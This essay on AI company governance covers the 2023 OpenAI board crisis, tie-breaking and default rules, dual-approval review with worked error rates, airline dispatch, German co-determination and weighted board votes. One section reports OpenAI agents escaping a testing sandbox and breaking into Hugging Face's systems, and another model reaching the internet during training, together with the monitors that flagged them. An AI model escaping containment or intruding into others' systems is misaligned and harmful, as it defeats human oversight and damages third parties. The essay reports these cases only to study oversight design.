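Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They concluded that trust between the old board and Altman and Brockman had broken down. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had acted quickly and did not warn the people most affected, investigate fully or give Altman a chance to answer. Its decision, they concluded, was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of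 development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

The summary does not set out the evidence, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed it. The lawyers' client was also the board that had replaced the one under review, and it was working with the chief executive the previous board had dismissed. That is a reason for caution, though not proof of bias. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

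Some of the findings are also narrower than they seem. Hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. A board usually has to decide whether he is still the right person for the job, and WilmerHale accepted that this decision belonged to the directors. The finding about safety is similarly narrow, because the directors may have worried that they would not hear about a dangerous model even if they had no complaint about any particular one. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Lopatto (2026). If there is no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe, part-time directors depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them.

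### Why the decision did not hold

One reading is that the directors did their duty but were defeated by stronger forces. Their job was to make sure the company served its mission, and they had concluded they could not rely on what Altman told them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He also said that a board could not accept the release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. However, Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side, and Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume the facts. Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review.

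Altman's account is very different. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said that the board had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). The directors do seem to have been badly prepared. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, which suggests that nobody had asked them.

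The directors' defence is that they could not ask around without Altman finding out, and that he was already trying to remove one of them. This explains why they kept the vote secret, but not why they still had so little to tell the staff on the Friday afternoon, when they no longer had anything to hide from Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024, six months later, when it was too late to make a difference.

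The directors' choice of Murati shows the problem most clearly. She had supplied much of the evidence, and they seem to have assumed that she would defend the result. But she described her complaints as "completely management related" and said that she had wanted Altman to lead more clearly, which did not mean that she wanted him to go. According to Toner, Murati told the board that she would serve only if it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought that Murati's own support would have made it legitimate: "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Altman and Brockman were on the phone while the board and Murati each waited for the other to vouch for the dismissal.

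The employees' motives are harder to establish. They wrote that the board had undermined "our mission and company", but many of them also held a stake in a business worth more than $80 billion, and that stake would be worth far less if their colleagues left. They could have signed because they believed in the mission, because they wanted to protect their finances, or because everyone else had signed. Sutskever said that he was not worried about his own equity. He also recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. In principle she may have been right, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company, but her answer was unlikely to win over staff who had joined to build AI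 at OpenAI.

The first two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. The board had good grounds for concern and probably the legal power to act, but it acted badly. Nobody can know whether better preparation would have been enough. A fuller explanation and a successor who had agreed to defend it might have kept some staff from signing, but Microsoft's offer would still have been there.

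Nadella's offer to take on OpenAI's employees as a group mattered more than the number of signatures, because a board has formal power over a company's contracts, property and name but not over employees who resign. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of an almost empty company while Altman and his colleagues continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have dismissed him. This would arguably have been a worse result than surrender, since the board's purpose was to oversee that work.

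The directors still had some power. Employees and investors could demand a new board, but only the existing directors could appoint one without a fight in court. The employees had good reason to ask for new appointments as well as resignations, because if every director had just resigned, nobody would have had undisputed authority over OpenAI. The directors won concessions in return for their signatures: D'Angelo stayed on the board, an outside firm investigated, and Altman spent his first months back without a board seat.

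## Deciding in advance what happens when there is no agreement

The default outcome often matters more than the tie-breaker. It applies as soon as a vote ties, while a tie-breaker needs time to hear the arguments and may be ill, have a conflict of interest or not yet be appointed. Directors who prefer the default can also get it by refusing every compromise.

As the example of the six divided directors showed, a three-three tie stops a release that needs the board's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the board votes to halt it. The choice of rule matters even before anyone knows how the directors will vote. If each of the six is equally likely to vote either way, and they vote independently, the release goes ahead 34% of the time when it needs their approval and 66% of the time when they must vote to halt it.

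A company can use both kinds of rule. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, but it must act to do so.

### Two keys or either key

Under a *two-key rule*, a proposal goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. Under an *either-key rule*, one approval is enough. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared organisations built on these two principles, which they called hierarchies and polyarchies respectively. They assumed that everyone sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones, and studied how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes.

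Suppose two reviewers independently check each new model. Each misses a danger 20% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. Under the two-key rule, a dangerous model gets through only if both reviewers miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The rule also blocks 19% of safe models, because both reviewers approve a safe model only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

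Under the either-key rule, the company stops a dangerous model only if both reviewers spot the danger. That happens 64% of the time, so 36% of dangerous models get through. But the rule blocks only 1% of safe models.

| Rule | Dangerous models let through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 1% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 10.4% | 2.8% |

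The last row assumes a third reviewer who is as fallible and as independent as the other two. This arrangement does better than a single reviewer on both counts. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on decisions shared by people and machines, intermediate structures can achieve trade-offs that pure hierarchies and polyarchies cannot, but they require consulting more people. Here the company would need the third reviewer for 32% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones.

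All these figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 10% of dangerous models have a flaw that neither reviewer can find, perhaps because both rely on the same tests, and that each reviewer also misses one in nine of the other dangerous models. Each still misses 20% overall, but the two-key rule now lets through 11% of dangerous models instead of 4%. If the two reviewers always miss the same models, the rule lets through 20%, and the second reviewer adds no protection.

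Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly AI reviewers' mistakes are correlated, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. For bad items, the average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. In their statistical model, this correlation would let about 10% of dangerous models past our two reviewers. When Li and Hai asked the same model repeatedly, the typical correlation was close to 1, so a company that uses one AI system as both reviewers in effect has only one reviewer.

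The study did not cover human reviewers, whose mistakes may be more or less alike than those in the study. But two managers at one company usually read the same test results and answer to the same chief executive. Requiring a second person's approval probably helps most when that person has different evidence and a different boss.

### Comparing expected costs

The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on what should happen after a disagreement. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given that the reviewers have split over it. Let *D* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *W* the cost of holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is the better default if

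*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, releasing a dangerous model costs $1 billion, and holding back a safe one costs $10 million. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. Two independent reviewers disagree about 64 of the dangerous models and 1,764 of the safe ones, so 3.5% of the 1,828 disputed models are dangerous. Releasing a disputed model has an expected cost of about $35 million, compared with about $9.7 million for holding it back, so the company should require both reviewers to approve a release.

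If only 0.5% of new models are dangerous, *p* falls to 0.9%. Releasing now has an expected cost of $8.9 million, against $9.9 million for holding back, so the either-key rule becomes slightly better. The choice of rule depends on whether the true figure is 2% or 0.5%, and I doubt anyone could tell which it is for a new kind of AI system.

The reviewers' error rates are guesses too. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) mentions a test of Sah and Stiglitz's predictions that used mutual funds, whose bad investments eventually show up in their returns. But a company that holds back a safe model may never learn that it was safe, so it cannot easily count its false alarms. The people who estimate the error rates may also prefer a particular answer, which could bias their estimates.

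It is safer for the company to find the value of *p* at which the answer changes, which is about 1% with these costs, and then ask whether anyone has good evidence that the danger after a split is lower than that. Li and Hai similarly suggest looking for the voting rule that stays best across a plausible range of costs and probabilities. Even then, a large enough *D* would justify holding back every model, whatever the reviewers thought. Much also depends on whose losses count, since the company bears most of the loss from a delay while the public may bear most of the loss from a disaster.

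### Pilots and dispatchers

American airlines have used a two-key rule for decades. Each flight has a pilot in command and a *dispatcher*, who helps to plan the flight and monitors it from the ground. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation rules, in eCFR's *Flight Operations*, makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If either thinks it cannot, the dispatcher must cancel the flight or change the plan, so they don't need a casting vote to settle a disagreement.

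A plane in the air cannot wait for the pilot and dispatcher to agree, so a different rule applies after take-off. Under eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, the pilot may not continue towards an airport if she or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot be completed safely, unless she believes there is no safer option. In an emergency, the dispatcher must warn the pilot, find out her decision and have it recorded. He may act alone only if he cannot reach her. The aviation regulator confirmed in a legal interpretation that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the pilot's judgment (FAA, 2010). Anyone who departs from the rules in an emergency must report it in writing afterwards.

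Pilots and dispatchers have advantages that the reviewers of an AI model lack. They can consult published weather minimums, and they find out within hours whether the plane landed safely. The pilot also has a strong personal reason to refuse a dangerous flight. But commercial pressure can still affect pilots and dispatchers. According to the FAA's *AC 120 101 CHG 1*, accident investigators recommended that the regulator tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

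### When doing nothing means carrying on

A rule about releases does not help when the danger comes from a training run, or from an AI agent that is already carrying out tasks. If six directors split three to three over whether to stop a run, the run continues. The three who want to stop it cannot use their power to refuse a release, because nobody has proposed one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company's rules can leave a gap before deployment. Systems with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needed adequate safeguards before deployment. Only "Critical" systems, which could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needed them during development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated testing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because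 this happened during testing, a board that voted only on releases would have had no decision to make.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test, since OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong. In September another model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A board could perhaps meet within 30 hours but hardly within 18 minutes.

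The board therefore has to set the default beforehand and leave staff and software to apply it. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Those who want to continue must then find evidence that the alert is false. Software can apply the same default faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's systems automatically stop a job if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

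These are OpenAI's accounts of its own procedures, and an expectation that staff will pause works only if they are willing to annoy their colleagues. The rule for restarting matters too. For some long-running agents, OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. The person who wants the work finished therefore decides whether to restart it.

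A stricter arrangement would let anyone stop the activity but require everyone's agreement to restart it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's rules, proposed something close to this. Four groups would all have to approve development past a checkpoint, and each would have a "big red button" for emergencies.

Stopping must itself be safe. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, with some loss of time and money. But an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more harm by stopping at once than by finishing the transfer. Whoever is in charge of such an agent may need the power to choose the safest way to end the task.

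### Approvals that lapse

The board can also require new approval for work to continue. It might permit a training run for two weeks, after which the run stops unless the board renews its permission. A three-three tie on renewal would then stop the run, just as a tie would block a release that needed approval.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves in this direction by proposing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers should review it, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Three managers as independent and as fallible as the reviewers in our example would let through 0.8% of dangerous runs and block 27% of safe ones. The proposal covers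 only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

Airlines already work with approvals that lapse. If a domestic flight spends more than an hour at an intermediate airport, it needs a new authorisation from a dispatcher. The rules for de-icing are more precise. Crews use tables to estimate how long the fluid will keep ice off the wings, and once the longest time in the table has passed, the plane may take off only after a new check, another approved procedure or a fresh treatment. The permission to take off lasts about as long as the evidence behind it stays reliable. That seems a better way to decide when an approval for AI training should expire than using the dates of board meetings.

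A company can also tie renewal to how much compute a run has used. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. But doubling leaves long gaps late in a run. If a run uses 64 units of compute and the tests come at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the run uses half its compute between the last two tests.

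Capability would be a more direct trigger, if companies could measure it well. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They favour a measure based partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that scores would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Whoever designs the rules might therefore make an approval lapse on a fixed date, at a compute limit or after a worrying test result, whichever comes first.

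Approvals that lapse unless renewed also have weaknesses. If renewals come every few days, reviewers may sign them without reading the evidence. If only the full board can renew, three of six directors can stop a run by staying away, and a vacant seat can stop a run even when no director opposes it.

### Hold-up and the cost of delay

Someone with a veto can use it to demand unrelated concessions, which economists call *hold-up*. If holding back a safe model costs $10 million, a reviewer who doesn't really object could demand almost that much in budget or staff before signing. Requiring written safety reasons makes this harder, though a determined reviewer can usually find some. Treating silence as approval after a deadline would also help, but it would let a dangerous model through if the reviewer fell ill. It is safer to pass the question at the deadline to a named substitute with the same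 power to refuse.

Even without a veto, if a halt needs agreement, a director who wants the release can demand concessions in return for supporting the halt. A veto may also affect who becomes head of safety, since a chief executive who has to give the holder of that job a veto has a reason to appoint somebody unlikely to use it. The appointment therefore needs as much protection as the veto.

Delay can harm safety as well as profits. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI restricted its research systems in August 2026, the new standards caused significant costs and delays, and many jobs stayed paused until engineers could upgrade their environments. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work to secure systems, which suggests that a blanket pause can delay the research meant to make it safe to resume.

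According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If a less careful company takes the lead, one company's caution may achieve little. OpenAI proposes common standards but does not specify how anyone would enforce them.

The case for a different default is clearest when the delay holds up a repair. Suppose a flaw in a model already in use costs its users $2 million a day, and a full review of the fix would take ten days, so waiting would cost them $20 million. If the fix has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage, releasing it immediately has an expected cost of $5 million. Returning to an earlier, approved version might be cheaper than either.

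A company could let one authorised person withdraw a model or restore an earlier version, and require two approvals for anything that adds capabilities. One approval could also be enough for a new fix if the company can reverse it, with a written report afterwards. Defensive tools are harder to exempt from the second approval, because a system that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also help attackers exploit them. The company could first give such a tool to a small group of defenders, and require two approvals for a wider release.

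## Tie-breakers inside the board

A good default limits the harm a tie can do, but some questions still need a decision, such as who should be the next chief executive. A company can prepare for ties on these questions by having an odd number of board seats, adding a neutral member, giving the chair a second vote, weighting directors' votes differently, or leaving some decisions to a committee. Each method gives somebody extra power, and that person often belongs to one of the two sides.

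Germany has used two of these devices for decades. A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a *supervisory board*, which appoints and oversees the managers. Under *co-determination*, employees choose some of the supervisory board's members, and in many large companies they choose half. German law therefore has to provide a way to break ties between the shareholders' side and the employees' side. A 1951 law for coal and steel companies adds a neutral member, and a 1976 law for most other large companies gives the chair a second vote.

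### An odd number of seats

An odd number of seats works best when directors decide independently. The director whose view falls in the middle then has the most influence, and that may be a different person in each dispute.

If the board divides into fixed blocs of four and three, the majority has little reason to compromise because the minority has little to bargain with. When two parties argue over who should fill the seventh seat, they are therefore arguing over control of the company.

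A bloc can also gain control by changing the number of seats or removing a director. Altman's side might have gained control of OpenAI's board if Toner had resigned.

### Germany's neutral member

The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951) covers coal, iron and steel companies that usually have more than 1,000 employees. It sets up a supervisory board of eleven members, with five from the shareholders' side, five from the employees' side, and the eleventh from neither. The eleventh member may not work at the company, have a significant economic interest in it, or represent or work for a trade union or an employers' association. Anyone who represented or worked for one in the previous year is also excluded. One of the five members on each side must meet the same conditions.

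The other ten members propose the neutral member by a majority of all their votes, which must include at least three from each side. The body that elects the supervisory board, normally the shareholders' meeting, then votes on the proposal.

If the ten cannot agree, or the electing body rejects their candidate, each side chooses two people for a conciliation committee. The committee has a month to propose three candidates. The electing body may reject all three for important reasons, which it must state, and the committee can ask a court to review the rejection. If the court finds it unjustified, the electing body must choose one of the three. If the court upholds the rejection, the committee proposes three more people, and the same rules apply. The electing body may choose freely only if the court upholds a second rejection or the committee proposes nobody.

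The German procedure always ends with an appointment, unlike the arrangement for the independent seat at QLess. The conciliation committee can proceed with only two of its four members, so neither side can block it by staying away.

But the procedure favours the shareholders. If their two committee members refuse every name, the committee will probably propose nobody, and the electing body can choose anyone. In theory, this gives the employees more reason than the shareholders to compromise over the neutral member. A company that copied this procedure could remove the advantage by letting a court or another outsider make the final choice.

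Once in office, the neutral member is fairly secure, because only a court can remove her, for good cause and at the request of at least three board members. But if she wants another term, she will need votes from both sides, and she may be tempted to please each in turn rather than judge every question on its merits. Limiting her to one long term would help prevent this.

### How much power one vote can have

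Suppose all eleven members vote and each side votes together. A motion needs six votes. The shareholders' side has five, the employees' side has five and the neutral member has one, so none of the three can pass a motion alone, but any two can pass one together.

The *Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power by counting the winning combinations that would lose without that voter. Here any two of the three voters can win together, and each pair would lose if either member left. If all three vote the same way, nobody is decisive, because the other two would still win. Each voter therefore holds two of the six decisive positions, or a third of the power.

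The *Shapley–Shubik index* measures how often each voter's votes bring the total to six when the voters join a coalition one at a time. The second voter to join always does this. Each voter comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each again has a third of the power.

One neutral member thus has as much power as the five people on either side. The law allows bigger companies to have boards of 21 members, with ten on each side, and the neutral member still has a third of the power.

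The result depends on each bloc voting together. If all eleven members voted independently, with an equal chance of voting for or against, the neutral member would be decisive only when the other ten split five to five. That would happen about 25% of the time, and every other member would be decisive just as often. The indices also measure how often her vote could be decisive, without accounting for which side she tends to agree with. If she nearly always agrees with the shareholders' side, that side has a six-to-five majority in practice.

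### The chair's second vote

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) applies to companies that normally have more than 2,000 employees and do not fall under the coal and steel law. The supervisory board has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce, with half from each side and no neutral member. If a vote ties, the board votes again on the same matter. If the second vote also ties, the chair, but never the vice-chair, has a *casting vote*, an extra vote that breaks the tie.

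This makes the choice of chair decisive. The board first tries to elect a chair and a vice-chair by two-thirds of its full membership, which is eight votes on a board of twelve. If it fails, the shareholders' side elects the chair and the employees' side elects the vice-chair. The shareholders' side can therefore vote down any candidate it dislikes and then choose the chair alone. The trade union IG Metall says this always gives the shareholders one more vote in a tie.

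On a board of twelve, the casting vote in effect gives the shareholders' side seven votes out of thirteen. That side can pass any ordinary motion alone, and the employees' side can never change the result. The shareholders' side therefore has all the power on both indices, although each side has six seats.

But the casting vote applies only in a tie. If one of the six shareholders' representatives votes with the employees, the employees' side wins seven to five, and if one abstains, it wins six to five, because the law requires only a majority of the votes cast. A wavering shareholders' representative can therefore demand concessions from the rest of her side. The employees' side has a similar weakness, since one of its seats must go to a senior member of staff, who may often agree with management.

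The employees' representatives cannot prevent a valid meeting by staying away, because a quorum is half of the full membership and the six shareholders' representatives can form one alone.

The law has a slower procedure for appointing the executives who run the company. On a board of twelve, it works as follows:

1. The board votes, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the members' votes, which is eight.
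2. If nobody gets eight votes, a mediation committee has one month to propose a candidate. It consists of the chair, the vice-chair and one more member from each side. Board members may propose other candidates too, and a candidate now needs a majority of the members, which is seven.
3. If nobody gets seven votes, the board votes again, and this time the chair has two votes. Six shareholders' representatives who agree can now reach seven.

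The same steps apply to dismissing an executive. The mediation committee can also split two to two, but this matters less because the committee only makes proposals.

A united shareholders' side can therefore always get its candidate, but it may need three rounds of voting and about a month. In that time the employees' side can explain its objections and try to persuade one of the six members on the shareholders' side. This seems a good way to choose a chief executive, since the delay does little harm and the new executive will need the employees' cooperation, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to stop an AI system that is already causing harm.

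How often chairs use their second vote would be a poor measure of its influence. If everyone knows the shareholders' side can win the final vote, the employees' side has good reason to settle beforehand, so a chair may get his way without ever casting a second vote. It would also be hard to learn which tie-breaker works better by comparing companies under the two laws, because coal and steel companies differ from others in many ways besides their boards.

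### Which rules encourage compromise

Suppose a board must decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Three directors want no more testing, three want six more months, and a neutral seventh wants two. Each director prefers whichever plan is closest to her own.

A two-month plan will beat any other. The neutral member and the three directors who want no tests will support it over a longer plan, and she and the three cautious directors will support it over a shorter one. Both sides therefore have a reason to move towards two months before the vote.

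Instead of adding a neutral member, the board could give a casting vote to its chair, who is one of the six directors. It would then release immediately if she wants that, or test for another six months if she is one of the cautious directors. The chair's side may still concede a little to avoid a quarrel. For example, if the directors who want an immediate release think that overruling the others would do as much harm as a two-week delay, they should accept up to two weeks of tests.

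A neutral member can also encourage directors to exaggerate if she splits the difference between their proposals. If one side proposes zero months and the other six, she chooses three, so the cautious directors can get the six months they want by asking for twelve. The company can prevent this by requiring her to choose one side's final proposal without changing it, because an extreme proposal would then probably lose.

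The tie-breaker also needs to understand the question. Without technical knowledge, she may side with management just because she hears more from it. The company could give her a budget to hire her own advisers, though she would still make the decision herself.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to gain more independence from its owner. Its founders believed that no single company should control the kind of powerful AI they were researching. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes The Wall Street Journal. Later accounts describe a plan for a board shared between DeepMind, Google and independent members.

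If Google, DeepMind and the independent members had held three seats each, a motion would have needed five of the nine votes, so any two groups could have outvoted the third. By the voting-power calculation, Google would have had a third of the power instead of all of it. DeepMind and the independent members could have overruled Google on how to run a laboratory that it owned and paid for.

In April 2021, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the negotiations were over. He said an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would fill most of the seats. The board might give good advice, but its other members could not outvote the executives if the executives voted together.

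DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to a new role as chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over running the lab day to day. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president who reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

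The timing of the negotiations probably mattered more than the details of the proposed board. Google already owned DeepMind and would keep control if the talks failed, so it could wait and had no need to accept any of the proposals. Founders who want independent directors to hold the balance of power should write that into the charter before they sell the company, while the buyer still needs their agreement.

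### Weighted votes and Thinking Machines Lab

Under section 141(d) of the Delaware Code, only the charter can give directors unequal votes. A chair's casting vote probably falls under this rule, because it gives the chair more voting power than the other directors. According to *Venture Capital* (2019), a post on a website for deal lawyers about a memo by the law firm Mintz, many of the vetoes that investors obtain for their directors by contract also involve unequal voting. If a company puts such a veto or a casting vote only in a contract or its bylaws, it may discover during a dispute that the provision is invalid.

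The most extreme recent example is Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms of a planned $2 billion investment would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other directors one each. A motion would need five of the nine votes, so she could pass or block any motion however the others voted, and the board could never tie.

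Section 141(d) would add to this power. If directors have unequal votes, "a majority of the directors" means a majority of their votes. Read literally, this also applies to the quorum, so Murati could hold a valid meeting by herself, and the other four could not hold one without her. George Farley could not hold a valid meeting by himself when he acted as the board of Applied Energetics. Unless the charter or bylaws provided otherwise, Murati would also have her extra votes on any committee she joined. A company that wanted to give one director a majority of the votes could still require at least two others to attend, so that other directors would hear her reasons.

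A weighted vote of this kind gives a founder a majority on the board, so she wins a dispute the first time the board votes. A founder who controls only the shareholder vote can replace directors who oppose her, but this may take time and attract attention. Murati would apparently have had strong support among the shareholders too, since the reported terms also gave the founding team shares with 100 times the normal votes.

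Garfinkle (2025) asked investors about the arrangement in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called it "a governance innovation" because it stops investors from taking over a board as they gain seats in successive funding rounds. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures said it "invalidates the core function of the board", since the other directors would have no real say in decisions such as a sale of the company. I think both are right, but Okike's objection matters more at a company whose mistakes could hurt people outside it. The problem Sands describes has milder solutions, such as a limit on the number of seats investors may hold.

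Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said investors might accept such terms because they could expect to get their money back even if the company failed. A larger company, he said, would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire Murati and her team. That protects only the investors from a bad decision by the founder.

The terms became public before the investors had completed the deal, and the company declined to comment, so the reports do not show whether Murati ever received this vote. The round closed in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia estuda aporte de US$ 2,5 bilhões na Thinking Machines* (2026). If Thinking Machines is a Delaware company, any such clause has to be in the charter it files with the state, and an investor or employee can ask for a copy.

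Murati could not keep her team together, whatever voting power she had. By January 2026 three other founders, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, were unhappy with the company's direction. They had urged her to strike a deal, and Meta had discussed buying the company, according to Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. Zoph and two others wanted him to have more power over decisions, according to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Murati dismissed Zoph. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that week that three members of the founding team were returning to OpenAI.

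The dispute at Thinking Machines seems to have taken place among the founders rather than in a boardroom vote, and a weighted vote could not have settled it. People who disagreed with the company's leadership could leave, as at OpenAI in 2023, but at Thinking Machines the chief executive stayed and some of her colleagues left.

The need for funding may limit her power more than the other directors can. Garfinkle noted that later investors will ask for more ordinary rules if a company's performance is mediocre. Exame reported that Thinking Machines failed to complete a round at a $50 billion valuation, and by September 2026 the company was negotiating again. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put the new round at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from the chipmaker Nvidia. An investor providing that much could insist on equal votes for all directors,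 though it might prefer to deal with the founder alone.

According to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026), Murati herself has argued that AI has too few structural checks. A board that can outvote its chief executive is one such check, and the reported terms would have removed it.

Unlike a weighted vote, a *mirrored vote* follows the proportions in which the other holders voted, so it leaves an even split tied. The founders of Anthropic have agreed to use mirrored voting in some form.

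### When the decisive person is absent

All of these devices can fail if a single person does not vote:

| Board | Who wins if everyone votes | What one absence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocs of four and three | The bloc of four | If one of the four is absent, the vote ties |
| Two blocs of five and a neutral member | The bloc that the neutral member joins | If she is absent, the vote ties |
| Two blocs of six, with a second vote for the chair | The chair's bloc | If one of that bloc does not vote, the other bloc wins |
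| One director with five votes and four with one each | The director with five votes | If she is absent, there may be no quorum |

German law reduces the danger by letting absent members send written votes, and the chair can also cast the second vote in writing. Delaware directors cannot send a substitute or a written vote to a board meeting. They can join by telephone, which helps a director who is travelling but not one who is ill or has a conflict of interest.

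### Leaving the decision to a committee

Committees are easier to protect against absences. Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code lets the board name directors as alternates for committee members who are absent or disqualified. The bylaws can also let the remaining members unanimously choose a replacement from the board. If one member of a three-person safety committee has a personal stake in a release, an alternate can restore the odd number before the vote.

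A committee breaks a tie by leaving some directors out, so the power goes to whoever chooses its members. Suppose a board of six, split three to three, sends release decisions to a committee of three. If two members come from one bloc and one from the other, those two can decide every release. The bloc with only one member would have little reason to agree to this unless it got something in return. Such trades can work well. For example, the more cautious directors might accept a minority on the budget committee in return for a majority on the safety committee.

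Unless the charter, the bylaws or the board's resolution forbids it, a committee may also delegate any or all of its powers to a subcommittee with only one member. Two of the three members could thus let one of them decide alone. A resolution that creates a safety committee should rule this out, or at least limit it to emergencies.

The company has to create the committee before the dispute begins, since directors who tie over a release will probably also tie over who should decide about it. It also has to protect the committee from later majorities. If the board created the committee by an ordinary resolution, a majority can usually change its members or abolish it in the same way, perhaps shortly before it is due to refuse a release. A clause in the charter is much harder to change. Without one, the committee is safest when the board is evenly divided over a release, because the directors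 will probably not agree on abolishing the committee either.

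## Sending the dispute outside the board: experts, courts and attorneys general

If the directors do not trust anyone on the board to break a tie, they can send the question to an outsider. In an *expert determination*, both sides agree beforehand to accept a specialist's answer to a particular technical question. Buyers and sellers of companies often use one after a merger to have an accountant work out how much the buyer still owes. In *arbitration*, a private judge hears both sides, decides questions of law as well as fact, and makes a ruling that courts will enforce and rarely reopen. The company can also ask an adviser, whose answer it is free to ignore.

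The contract should say whether the outside decision-maker is an expert or an arbitrator. In *Penton v. Informa* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a merger agreement under which an accounting firm would settle payment disputes as an expert, not an arbitrator. The court held that the firm therefore could not use evidence from outside the agreement to decide what the agreement meant. An AI company whose rules forbid the release of a "dangerous" model would need to define the word or expressly let its experts interpret it.

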